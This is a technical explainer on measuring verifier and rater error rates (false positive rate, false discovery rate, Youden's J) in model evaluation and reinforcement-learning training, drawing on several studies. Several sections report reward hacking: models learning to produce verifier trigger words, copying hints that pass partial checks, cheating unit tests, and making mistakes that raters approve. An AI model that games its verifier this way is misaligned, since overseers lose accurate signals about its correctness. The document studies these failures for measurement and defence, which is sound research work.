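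If no program passes for a task, the task's FDR is zero divided by zero, so a report that averages FDR over tasks has to decide how to treat it. Benjamini and Hochberg set the proportion to zero when there are no discoveries, but here that would give a weak model a perfect FDR on the tasks it cannot do. To reduce the number of such tasks, Stroebl and colleagues drew 1,000 programs per HumanEval task from one weak model, Command Light. For the tasks that remained, they calculated bounds by assuming that either all or none of the missing passing programs would have been correct.

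Excluding tasks can fix a rate in advance. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and a larger set of tests to set the gold labels. They left out 14 HumanEval tasks and 29 tasks from MBPP, a second set of programming problems, because some programs passed the larger set but failed the original tests. No correct program for the remaining tasks fails the original tests, so the TPR is 100% by construction. They also removed 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the larger set, whichever model had written it. The main cause was a grading bug, and keeping these tasks would have risked counting correct programs as false positives.

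The rated outputs may also be unusual. When Wang and colleagues compared models and datasets, they used the one solution out of 256 that a reward model scored highest. The FDR among typical solutions could be quite different. They report a higher FDR for pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts reaches the right answer, so flawed reasoning has N chances to produce it.

### Recomputing the rate

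The most reliable check is to rebuild the two-by-two table. If the report gives percentages instead of counts, three suitable percentages are enough. You can calculate the FPR from any row of this table.

| Known rates | FPR |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, approval rate, FDR | A × FDR / (1 − a) |
| Accuracy, approval rate, TPR | (A − ah) / (1 − a) |
| Accuracy, TPR, FDR | [ah / (1 − a)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] |

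For the 1,000 outputs, the top row gives 0.7 × 0.0857/0.2 = 30%.

Suppose a paper about those raters gives an accuracy of 80%, an approval rate of 70%, a TPR of 80% and a "false positive rate" of 20%, which it doesn't define. The middle row gives an FPR of (0.7 − 0.64)/0.2 = 30%. Dividing the wrong-and-approved share, 0.7 − 0.64 = 6%, by the approval rate gives an FDR of 8.6%. The reported 20% matches neither. It equals 1 minus the TPR, the share of correct outputs that the raters rejected, so the authors must have counted rejections as positives.

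The accuracy and the FDR alone are enough to find an upper limit on the FPR. The TPR cannot exceed 100%, so setting h to 1 in the bottom row gives the largest possible FPR. At 80% accuracy and an FDR of 8.6%, that is 4 × 0.094, or about 37.5%. Without the model's accuracy, the FDR sets no useful limit on the FPR.

These formulas require all the rates to come from the same outputs, pooled in the same way. If the authors averaged each rate over questions, or measured the TPR and the FPR on different questions, the result is approximate.

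### Do weaker models produce more false positives?

Two findings seem to contradict each other because they use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues write that weaker models are more likely than stronger ones to produce false positives. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that weak models' mistakes are easier to detect, so fewer of them should get through.

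Stroebl and colleagues tested models ranging from early code generators to GPT-4o, using at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. Their graphs plot each model's accuracy on a single attempt against its accuracy among programs that pass the original tests. Stronger models have higher accuracy among passing programs. This accuracy is precision, or 1 − FDR, so the graphs show the FDR falling as models get stronger.

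Precision was the right quantity because they wanted to know whether a weak model could match a strong one by trying repeatedly until a program passed. It cannot if its accuracy among passing programs is below the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt. Several of the models they tested fell below GPT-4o by this measure.

Zhou and colleagues used 15 language models to solve problems and to judge solutions. The verifier received a problem and a solution without a reference answer, wrote out its reasoning, and labeled the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers report the TNR, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejected. On mathematics problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The FPR was therefore 32% on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions and 83% on Qwen3-32B's.

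Strong models tend to fail on harder problems, which alone might have changed the FPR. To prevent that, Zhou and colleagues calculated the TNR only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. They drew one wrong solution per problem from each model and averaged over eight draws. The difference in the FPR therefore comes from the solutions, not from a different set of problems. When another language model inspected the wrong solutions, it found fewer self-contradictions, basic errors and missing answers in stronger models' solutions. A strong model's mistake is more often an early slip, such as a missed case, followed by reasoning consistent with it.

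Both findings can hold for the same pair of models. The table combines the FPRs for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B with made-up accuracies of 40% and 85% and made-up TPRs of 90% and 100%.

| Per 1,000 solutions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 600 | 150 |
| Wrong solutions approved | 192 | about 125 |
| Correct solutions approved | 360 | 850 |
| FPR | 32% | 83% |
| Wrong-and-approved share | 19.2% | 12.5% |
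| FDR | 34.8% | 12.8% |

The verifier approves most of the stronger model's wrong solutions, but the stronger model makes so few mistakes that its approved solutions are more likely to be correct than the weaker model's. The claim that "weaker models produce more false positives" is therefore true here if it refers to the FDR or to the share of all solutions that are wrong and approved, but false if it refers to the FPR.

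But the FDR does not always fall. With the same FPRs and TPRs, the stronger model would have the higher FDR if its accuracy were below about 61%. Whether the FDR falls depends on how much more accurate the stronger model is and on how convincing each model's mistakes are.

Zhou and colleagues also measured something close to precision, the accuracy of the solutions that remain after GPT-4o has filtered them. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than the larger Gemma2-27B before filtering and 2.5 points less accurate afterward. The weaker model gained more because GPT-4o caught more of its mistakes, but its approved solutions were still slightly less reliable. (The measure is not pure precision. If GPT-4o rejected every solution to a problem, the researchers substituted the model's accuracy without filtering.)

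Their sampling would have given a misleading FDR. For each problem, the verifiers judged eight solutions per model, four correct and four wrong where possible. This balance does not bias the TPR or the TNR, because the first uses only correct solutions and the second only wrong ones. But it makes every model about 50% accurate in the sample. With the rates in the table, an FDR computed from this sample would be 26.2% for the weaker model and 45.4% for the stronger one, whereas in ordinary use the weaker model has the higher FDR. To interpret a reported precision or FDR, a reader therefore needs to know whether the researchers chose the proportion of wrong outputs themselves.

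### A replication that reversed the original finding

One citation has already confused the two rates. Iyengar describes replicating a rise in false-positive rates as capability increases, and credits Stroebl and colleagues with first observing it. Stroebl and colleagues reported the opposite, that the probability of a false positive "scales inversely with the true capability".

The explanation is that Iyengar calculated a different rate. The paper uses the standard definition of the FPR, the probability that a verifier accepts a wrong candidate. The HumanEval and MBPP data were the programs and test results that Stroebl and colleagues had released. On HumanEval, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. On MBPP, the rank correlation between accuracy and the FPR was 0.95 across 10 models. So in the released data, the FPR rises with capability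 and the FDR falls.

Both results can be correct, but the second is a new finding, not a replication. The abstract by Stroebl and colleagues may have contributed to the mix-up, because it mentions a "strong correlation" between a model's accuracy and its false-positive rate without giving the sign. Most readers would assume it is positive.

Between Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o, the FPR rose by a factor of about 21, while the TPR was 100% for both. The odds form shows that the FDR could still fall, but only if the odds of error fell by a larger factor. A drop that big is plausible for models so far apart. If the accuracies were 10% and 85%, for example, the odds of error would fall from 9 to 0.18, a factor of 51, and the FDR would fall from 11.9% to 5.2%. This check is rough because the accuracies are invented and both papers average over tasks.

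Iyengar also found a difference in the FPR that depended on how the passing threshold was set. Some verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, and the researcher chooses the threshold an answer must exceed to pass. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each model's answers, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Only 9 of the 19 reward models then passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often, about as many as expected by chance. The reward models had been giving higher scores to the stronger model's answers, both right and wrong.

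Human raters have no numerical threshold, but they can still become more lenient toward everything a model writes. If the FPR and the TPR both rise between two checkpoints, the raters may be approving more answers of every kind without getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers can't rule this out if a report gives only the FPR.

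## Choosing the rate that answers the question

Which rate to report depends on the question being asked. In the case where training raised accuracy from 50% to 80% and also made the remaining mistakes more convincing, four reasonable questions call for four different measures, two of which improved while the other two got worse.

| Question | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have wrong answers become more convincing? | FPR (with the TPR) | 30% (80%) | 60% (90%) |
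| How far can users trust an approved answer? | FDR | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| How many errors get through? | Wrong-and-approved share | 15% | 12% |
| How strongly does approval favor correct answers in training? | J = TPR − FPR | 0.5 | 0.3 |

### Have wrong answers become more convincing?

This question concerns only wrong answers, so the right measure is the FPR, whose denominator is the number of wrong answers. The FDR and the wrong-and-approved share also depend on how many mistakes the model makes.

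The FPR can also rise because the raters have changed. Suppose tired raters start to approve half of the outputs they would otherwise have rejected, whatever the content. The FPR rises from 30% to 65%, although the wrong outputs are no more convincing. The TPR also rises, from 80% to 90%, which is a sign that the raters have changed, because it would have stayed at 80% if only the wrong outputs had become more convincing.

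But the TPR alone can't show whether the raters or the outputs changed. The tired raters' rates of 65% and 90% are very close to the 60% and 90% in the table, where the cause was the model. When both rates rise, the researcher has to find out which changed, for example by having the same raters judge outputs from both checkpoints in mixed order. If they still approve more of the later model's wrong outputs, and the questions are comparable, that points to rater exploitation, even if they also approve more of its correct outputs.

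### How far can users trust an approved answer?

Someone who sees only approved answers wants to know the chance that a given answer is wrong, which is the FDR. The FPR doesn't help, because they would already have to know that the answer is wrong to apply it.

By this measure, the users in the table are better off. Of every 1,000 approved answers, 143 are wrong instead of 273, so people who act on them will be misled about half as often. A report that gave only the doubled FPR would leave out this improvement.

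The 14.3% applies only to a similar mix of questions, since harder ones would lower the model's accuracy and so raise the FDR.

### How many errors get through?

A company that has to repair the damage from bad answers cares about how many are approved, which is the wrong-and-approved share times the number of outputs. The share fell from 15% to 12%, but if the better model also doubles use from 1,000 outputs to 2,000, the number of approved errors rises from 150 to 240.

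The share of all outputs that are wrong but approved can rise while the FDR falls. Suppose a verifier approves every correct output. At first, 200 of 1,000 outputs are correct, and the verifier also approves 100 wrong ones. Later, 600 of 1,000 are correct, and it also approves 200 wrong ones. The FDR has fallen from 33.3% to 25%, but the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved has risen from 10% to 20%.

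Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by rewarding answers that a verifier approves. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) wanted a correction that reduces approved errors without reducing correct answers. They aimed it at the wrong-and-approved share because the FDR can fall while that share grows.

### Why the training signal depends on J

When approval is the reward, training depends on how much more reward correct answers receive than wrong ones. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same prompt. It then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely.

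Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when the verifier makes mistakes. Let approval earn a reward of 1 and rejection 0. A correct answer then earns h on average and a wrong answer earns f. The average over all answers is the approval rate, A = ah + (1 − a)f. Subtracting it gives

Correct answers: h − A = (1 − a)(h − f)

Wrong answers: f − A = −a(h − f)

The difference between the two lines is h − f, the TPR minus the FPR, which statisticians call Youden's index, J. For the 1,000 outputs in the two-by-two table, the average score, A, is 0.7. Correct answers score 0.1 above it and wrong ones 0.4 below it, so J is 0.5. Accuracy affects how far each kind of answer scores from the average, but it doesn't change J.

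GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √[A(1 − A)], which makes the difference J/σ. To find the effect on accuracy, Rad and colleagues first treat the model as choosing between one correct and one wrong answer to a prompt. A single parameter sets the log-odds of the wrong answer. An average training step lowers this parameter in proportion to a(1 − a)J/σ, and a small change in the parameter changes the accuracy by a(1 − a) times as much. Putting the two together,

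da/dt = η · (J/σ) · a²(1 − a)²

where η is the learning rate and t counts training steps. Every factor except J is positive as long as the model sometimes gets the prompt right and sometimes wrong. So accuracy climbs toward 100% if J is above 0, drifts without direction if J is 0, and declines toward zero if J is below 0. The last factor makes learning slow on prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

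The FDR is a poor substitute for J here, as three made-up verifiers show.

| Accuracy | FPR | TPR | FDR | J | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 80% | 60% | 0.5 | Learning |
| 95% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 0 | Drift |
| 95% | 90% | 70% | 6.3% | −0.2 | Decline |

The model should improve if the FDR is below the model's own error rate, even when most of the approved answers are wrong, as in the top row. By the odds form, the FDR is below the error rate exactly when f is less than h, which is when J is positive.

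In the case where exploitation is hidden, J fell from 0.5 to 0.3 while the FDR almost halved. Approved answers became more likely to be correct, but approval became a weaker guide for further training. J/σ fell proportionally less than J, from about 1.0 to 0.82.

Comparing verifiers by their precision during training can mislead for a similar reason. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write programs, using language models to predict whether each program would pass its tests. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.900 with the real tests. Both judges had a TPR above 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision. Its lower precision could be partly a result of the bad training, because each judge was grading the model it had trained. A badly trained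 model writes fewer correct programs, which lowers precision even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Plesner and colleagues therefore draw no general conclusion about whether precision or the TPR matters more.

### Testing the three regimes

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at random to produce chosen error rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 training steps. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy on separate validation problems.

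| J | FPR | TPR | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 100% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 90% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 30% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 100% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changes at zero, as predicted. At equal J, however, false positives reduce the gain more than false negatives do. With J at 0.3, rejecting 70% of correct programs left a gain of 3.2 points, while approving 70% of wrong ones left only 1.8.

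Rad and colleagues connect this to how fast errors disappear late in training, but by that part of their theory a verifier with no false negatives should do better, which is the opposite of what they found. The σ in the equation explains their finding better. At 12.8% accuracy, the verifier that rejects too much approves about 4% of programs, and the one that approves too much approves about 74%. Rewards vary less with the first verifier, so its σ is smaller, and its J/σ is 1.56, compared with 0.68 for the second. For these two verifiers, the advantage would disappear at 50% accuracy and reverse above it, so the finding may not hold for strong models.

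Under the theory, any positive J also leads to the same final accuracy, and errors only slow training down. The runs were too short to confirm this. The prediction also fails if developers add the common penalty for moving away from the starting model. Final accuracy then depends on J and is lower when the signal is weaker.

In most other experiments with random errors, training also tolerated a low J. Plesner and colleagues inverted all the test results for a randomly chosen share of groups. Inverting 20% of groups, which corresponds to a J of 0.6, left the average score within 1 point of training without errors. Inverting 30% lowered it by about 2 points, although the uncertainty is wide enough that the loss could be larger. But some models tolerate less error than others. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment by Lv in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped,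 although J was still 0.4.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In the theory, every wrong answer to a prompt has the same chance of approval. Real verifiers tend to approve some kinds of mistakes and not others, and a model can learn to make the kinds they approve.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested this with sums of decimal numbers and a verifier that approved any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something like Python code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly put it in front of sound reasoning, and accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. Collapse was possible even when the FPR started very low, so a J close to 1 at the start of training is little guarantee against it.

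In an experiment by Moya and colleagues, a model's accuracy collapsed even though J could not be negative, because the verifier never rejected a correct answer. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so the verifier approved answers that copied the hint. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier rejects. If its outputs matched that mixture, the FPR was 43% and J was 0.57. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier approved 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Since J was never negative, the simple theory would not have predicted a decline.

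Their explanation depends on the FDR. The verifier rewards approved errors and correct answers equally, so approved errors contribute to each training step in proportion to their share of approvals, which is the FDR. A higher FDR therefore pushes the model more strongly toward approved errors. A second effect can add to this push or oppose it, because a change that makes the model prefer correct answers to rejected ones may also make it prefer approved errors to correct answers. In simulations, accuracy improved when the starting FDR was 10%, improved and then declined when it was 30%, and declined from the beginning when it was 50%.

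Some consistent errors are harmless because training does not make them more common. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment by Zhang in which incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, while accuracy on other problems hardly changed. The verifier's records alone do not show which errors are harmful. Moya and colleagues prove that the records would look the same if every approved answer were correct, so gold labels are needed. With gold labels for a quarter of the approved answers, their correction raised accuracy on the digit task to 95.2%.

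These results all concern automatic verifiers, and applying J to human raters is an inference. In RLHF, the raters' J matters only as far as the reward model reproduces their verdicts. If the reward model gave every correct answer a score of h and every wrong one a score of f, the reweighting formula for RLHF would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^(βJ), so the effect would again depend on J. But raters who favor long or assertive answers make errors that a model can learn to trigger. With such raters, a positive J means that correct answers receive higher rewards on average, but accuracy may not keep rising.

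### Fine-tuning on approved outputs

Developers can also train the model to imitate only the approved outputs. The share of wrong examples in this training data is the FDR. The raters of the 1,000 outputs would supply 700 examples, 60 of them wrong. In the case that hides exploitation, the share of wrong examples falls from 150 in 550 to 120 in 840, even though the raters miss twice as large a share of the mistakes.

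A model that imitated the data perfectly would have an error rate equal to the FDR. One round of this training should therefore help if the FDR is below the model's current error rate, which is true exactly when J is positive. With the original raters, the error rate would fall from 20% to 8.6%, and a second round would lower it to 3.4% if the FPR stayed at 30%. But the FPR would probably rise, because every mistake in the data is one that raters approved, and a model that imitates those mistakes is likely to make more that they approve.

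A low FDR can still do harm if the few wrong examples teach a model a bad habit. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which six models first imitated worked solutions, only 1.2% of which cheated the tests. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their performance leveled off instead of collapsing. Keeping only the solutions that were really correct removed the inherited cheating.

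When the FDR is very high, it may be better not to filter at all. The survey also describes training that used the most common answer among a model's attempts as the label. A verifier with a precision of 25% to 39%, and so an FDR of 61% to 75%, improved the results when it was used to give some votes more weight, but made them worse when it was used to discard answers.

### Sampling until an answer passes

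The FDR also limits what a system can gain by generating answers until one passes. Iyengar gives an exact formula for this limit. Consider one question and assume that each attempt is independent. An attempt passes with probability A, and it is both correct and approved with probability ah. For the first approval to come on attempt k and be correct, the k − 1 earlier attempts must all fail to pass, which gives a probability of

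(1 − A)^(k−1) · ah

Adding this up over N attempts gives the chance of ending with a correct answer:

(ah/A) · [1 − (1 − A)^N]

The first factor, ah/A, is precision, or 1 − FDR, and more attempts do not change it. The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The same formula applies if the system makes all N attempts and picks one of the approved answers at random. Iyengar proves this by putting the attempts in random order, which makes the first approved answer a random pick from all the approved answers.

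With an accuracy of 20%, an FPR of 30% and a TPR of 80%, precision is 40%.

| Attempts | At least one attempt is correct | The chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 16% |
| 2 | 36% | 25.6% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 36.9% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 39.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 40% |

After ten attempts the model has very probably found a correct answer, but the system still submits a wrong one about 60% of the time. According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), no compute budget raises this ceiling on accuracy. Results from the first few attempts can look misleadingly good. In Iyengar's tests with a simulated verifier, a power law fitted to a few attempts kept predicting growth and was off by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 for the exact formula.

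The FPR is more informative than the FDR when the number of attempts, N, is small. Iyengar shows that false positives lower the chance of success by at most N times the FPR, compared with a verifier that has the same TPR and no false positives. With an FPR of 0.1% and ten attempts, the chance of success falls by at most one percentage point, even on a question so hard that the FDR is high.

Over many questions, the ceiling is the average of each question's own precision, not the precision of all approved answers pooled together.

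A system can sometimes do better by submitting the highest-scoring answer instead of any answer that passes. The precision among the very highest scores then limits how well it can do. In Iyengar's data, choosing the top-scoring answer got 86% to 93% of the MATH-500 mathematics problems right, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that language-model judges had approved. On the GPQA science questions, choosing the top-scoring answer got about 43% right, less than the 46% to 49% for choosing among answers that a single judge had approved.

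## Collecting the sample and the correctness labels

Researchers usually have raters judge only a sample of a checkpoint's outputs. How they choose the sample determines which rates they can calculate from it.

| Sampling plan | Rates the sample gives directly | What the other rates require |
|---|---|---|
| Random outputs | All of them | Nothing more |
| Chosen numbers of correct and wrong outputs | FPR, TPR | The model's accuracy |
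| Approved outputs only | FDR | The approval rate, and gold labels for some rejected outputs |
| Chosen numbers of approved and rejected outputs | FDR, share of rejected outputs that are wrong | The approval rate |

A random sample is the simplest plan, but it gives little information about the FPR of an accurate model. At 95% accuracy, 200 random outputs include only about 10 wrong ones.

### Balanced samples

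To get more wrong outputs, a researcher can select equal numbers of correct and wrong ones. This sampling keeps the FPR and TPR valid, but not the raw FDR.

The trained checkpoint in the case that hides exploitation has an accuracy of 80%, an FPR of 60% and a TPR of 90%. In a sample of 100 wrong and 100 correct outputs, raters approve 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the correct ones. The raw FDR is therefore 60/150, or 40%, which is what the FDR would be if the model were right half the time. In ordinary use, where the model is right 80% of the time, the FDR is 14.3%. Before training, accuracy was 50%, so a balanced sample gives the true FDR of 27.3%. Balanced samples from both checkpoints would therefore show the FDR rising from 27.3% to 40%, when it actually fell to 14.3%.

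Medical researchers have the same problem when they recruit sick and healthy people separately. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that such studies can't be used to estimate the probability of disease, before or after the test, and that they tend to include unusually clear-cut cases. To avoid that second problem, a balanced sample of outputs should draw its wrong outputs at random from all the wrong ones, not just the obvious failures.

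The weight used earlier to compare checkpoints at a common accuracy also recovers the true FDR from a balanced sample. If 50% of the sample is correct and the model's accuracy is 80%, each wrong output gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.2)/(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.25. The 60 approved wrong outputs then count as 15, and with 90 approved correct outputs, the FDR is 15/(15 + 90), or 14.3%. A researcher who balanced the sample must already have had gold labels for a larger pool, and only has to record that pool's accuracy before discarding the rest.

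Balancing within each question, as Zhou and colleagues did, also changes the FPR, because it gives easy and hard questions similar influence. Suppose a model gets an easy question wrong 10% of the time and a hard one 90% of the time. Raters approve 20% of the wrong answers to the easy question and 60% of those to the hard one. Equal numbers of wrong answers from each question give an FPR of 40%. But 90% of the model's wrong answers are to the hard question, so the FPR across all of them is 56%. Weighting each question's wrong answers by how often the model gets that question wrong corrects this.

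If gold labels are too expensive for a large pool, the approval rate can supply the accuracy. Solving A = ah + (1 − a)f for a gives

a = (A − f)/(h − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to language models that act as judges. For the trained checkpoint, the correction gives an accuracy of (0.84 − 0.6)/(0.9 − 0.6) = 80%. The denominator is J, so a small J magnifies every error. By the paper's variance formula, 100 wrong and 100 correct labeled outputs would determine this accuracy only to within about ±17 percentage points, even with an unlimited number of approvals.

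The rates in the formula must also come from the checkpoint being evaluated. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that researchers can reuse one set of labeled outputs for several models only if the judge's error rates are the same for each model. Rater exploitation violates that condition. With the FPR (30%) and TPR (80%) from before training, the formula gives an accuracy of (0.84 − 0.3)/0.5 = 108% for the trained model.

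### Audits of approved outputs

A developer may check only the outputs that raters approved, because those are the ones that reach users. Suppose raters approve 840 of 1,000 outputs, and an audit finds that 120 of the 840 are wrong. The FDR is 14.3%. The FPR is 120 divided by the number of all wrong outputs, which is unknown because nobody checked the 160 rejected outputs. The FPR could be anywhere from 43% (120/280), if all 160 were wrong, to 100%, if all were correct.

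The same audit before training would have found 150 wrong outputs among 550 approved, which is consistent with any FPR from 25% to 100%. Comparing the two audits wouldn't show whether the FPR rose or fell.

Labeling even a modest random sample of the rejected outputs greatly improves the estimate of the FPR. Suppose the developer checks 40 of the 160 rejected outputs and finds 20 wrong. Each checked output stands for four, so about 80 of the rejected outputs are wrong. Adding the 120 wrong outputs that raters approved gives a total of about 200, so the FPR is about 120/200, or 60%. Allowing for sampling error, the FPR is roughly between 54% and 68%.

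Without the scaling step, the FPR would wrongly come out as 120/140 (86%), and the TPR as 720/740 (97%) instead of 90%.

In medicine, this error is called verification bias. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that doctors often can't give everyone the definitive test. For example, when doctors use a PET scan to look for cancer that has spread, they can biopsy a spot that shows up on the scan, but a clear scan gives them nowhere to biopsy. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out the unchecked patients usually makes the test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low. For raters, this means the TPR and FPR both come out too high, as in the unscaled calculation.

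*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which 54% of 112 studies published in major medical journals had verification bias.

According to de Groot and colleagues, a test's predictive values remain unbiased if the decision to check a patient depends only on the test result, so an audit of approved outputs can give a sound FDR. If other information affects the decision, the predictive values can be biased. For example, a developer who mainly checks approved answers that users complained about will probably overestimate the FDR.

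The scaling step is the correction that Begg and Greenes developed for medical tests. It requires that outputs with the same verdict be chosen for checking at random. If the choice also depended on recorded details such as topic or length, de Groot and colleagues recommend multiple imputation, which fills in each missing label several times with plausible values based on similar cases.

Neither method makes up for having very few informative cases. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found that corrections fail when a study contains few false negatives, meaning sick people whom the test missed. The raters' FPR is similarly unreliable when few of the rejected answers that are checked turn out to be wrong. If the developer checked only 16 of the 160 rejected answers, finding one wrong answer would give an FPR of 92%,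 and finding four would give 75%.

Approved and rejected outputs should also be labeled the same way. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a physical test for elbow fractures, in which patients who tested positive were supposed to get an X-ray and the others a follow-up phone call. Some patients who tested negative had X-rays anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these X-rays to correct the results, the test's reliability in ruling out a fracture fell below the desired 97%. Having experts label the approved outputs and a quick automatic check label the rejected ones would create the same problem.

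### Each checkpoint's own errors or the same questions

A researcher comparing two checkpoints can use all the wrong outputs from each, or only those on questions that both checkpoints got wrong. Suppose each checkpoint answers the same 1,000 questions once, with these results.

| Wrong outputs | Approved before training | Approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 150 of 500 (30%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
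| On questions both checkpoints got wrong | 64 of 160 (40%) | 96 of 160 (60%) |
| On questions only the earlier one got wrong | 86 of 340 (25%) | None to judge |
| On questions only the later one got wrong | None to judge | 24 of 40 (60%) |

The top row shows how often raters miss each checkpoint's mistakes in practice. The FPR rose by 30 points, partly because the set of wrongly answered questions changed. Training fixed 340 answers whose mistakes raters had found relatively easy to spot.

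The questions in the second row are the same for both checkpoints, so its 20-point rise is better evidence that wrong answers became more convincing. This comparison would show no change in the earlier example, where a shift toward hard questions alone raised the FPR from 36% to 50%. If the later checkpoint's 200 wrong answers in that example were all to questions that the earlier checkpoint also got wrong, the FPR on those questions would be 50% for both.

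But the questions that both checkpoints got wrong are mostly hard, and there may be few of them. Comparing only these questions also leaves out the new mistakes in the bottom row, which could be the most misleading. A study should therefore report both comparisons. Even a rise on the same questions doesn't show that rewarding approval caused it, because a more capable model may make subtler mistakes whatever its reward. A control model trained on actual correctness would help separate the two causes.

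Medical tests also perform differently on different mixes of cases. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites an exercise test for heart disease whose ratio of true-positive rate to false-positive rate, h/f, was 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in those with higher.

For language models that judge answers, difficulty may affect the TPR more than the FPR. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers approved more of the correct solutions as problems became easier, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. In *Checking the Checkers*, verifiers rejected 49% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. So the TPR also needs a comparison limited to questions that both checkpoints got right.

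Wrong answers written for the study are a poor substitute for the model's own. *Checking the Checkers* reports an FPR of only 2.0% for the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, but the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted. Han cites an experiment in which 14 models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their own work, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

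### Faulty gold labels

Mistakes in the gold labels can make the FPR appear to rise with accuracy. Suppose labelers mark 5% of correct outputs as wrong, whatever the raters decided, and make no other mistakes. Raters approve 30% of the outputs that are actually wrong and 90% of those that are actually correct. The table gives the expected numbers per 1,000 outputs, with the number approved in parentheses.

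| Accuracy | Really wrong | Correct but labeled wrong | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 (150) | 25 (22.5) | 33% |
| 80% | 200 (60) | 40 (36) | 40% |
| 90% | 100 (30) | 45 (40.5) | 49% |
| 95% | 50 (15) | 47.5 (42.8) | 59% |

The true FPR is 30% in every row. As the model improves, there are fewer real mistakes and more correct outputs to mislabel, and raters approve most of the mislabeled ones. If ε is the share of correct outputs that labelers mark as wrong, then

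Measured FPR = [(1 − a)f + εah] / [(1 − a) + εa]

For a perfect model this equals h, because every output labeled wrong is actually correct. Someone comparing checkpoints at 50% and 90% accuracy would see the FPR rise by 16 points and might attribute the increase to exploitation.

Labeling errors also distort the FDR. At 90% accuracy, the raters approve 840 outputs, of which 30 are actually wrong but 70.5 are labeled wrong. The measured FDR is therefore 8.4%, more than twice the true 3.6%.

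The opposite mistake, marking wrong outputs as correct, leaves the FPR unchanged if it is independent of the raters' verdicts. But labelers and raters are likely to miss the same convincing errors. If raters approve 60 of 200 wrong outputs and labelers mark 20 of those 60 as correct, the measured FPR falls from 30% to 40/180, or 22%. This could hide exploitation, especially if the gold labels come from people only slightly more careful than the raters.

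Foody (2023) examined label errors by simulation in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*. Sensitivity, specificity and J are supposed not to depend on how common the positive cases are, but with imperfect reference labels they all did. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* likewise shows the gap between true and measured specificity rising steeply as a disease becomes more common. (Correct outputs play the part of sick patients here, and specificity is 1 − FPR.)

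In a large sample of real diagnostic studies, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found lower specificity where the disease was more common. Faulty reference tests could explain this, but so could a different mix of patients.

Bad labels can account for many apparent false positives. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the original tests for the MBPP programming problems accept 15.3% of "base-model samples that extended tests reject", but an audit found that only about half of these accepted samples are really wrong.

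In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, using the original tests, about three per problem, as the verifier. A second set of about 105 tests per problem in effect supplied the gold labels. During training, 2,821 programs earned a reward by passing the original tests but failed the second set.

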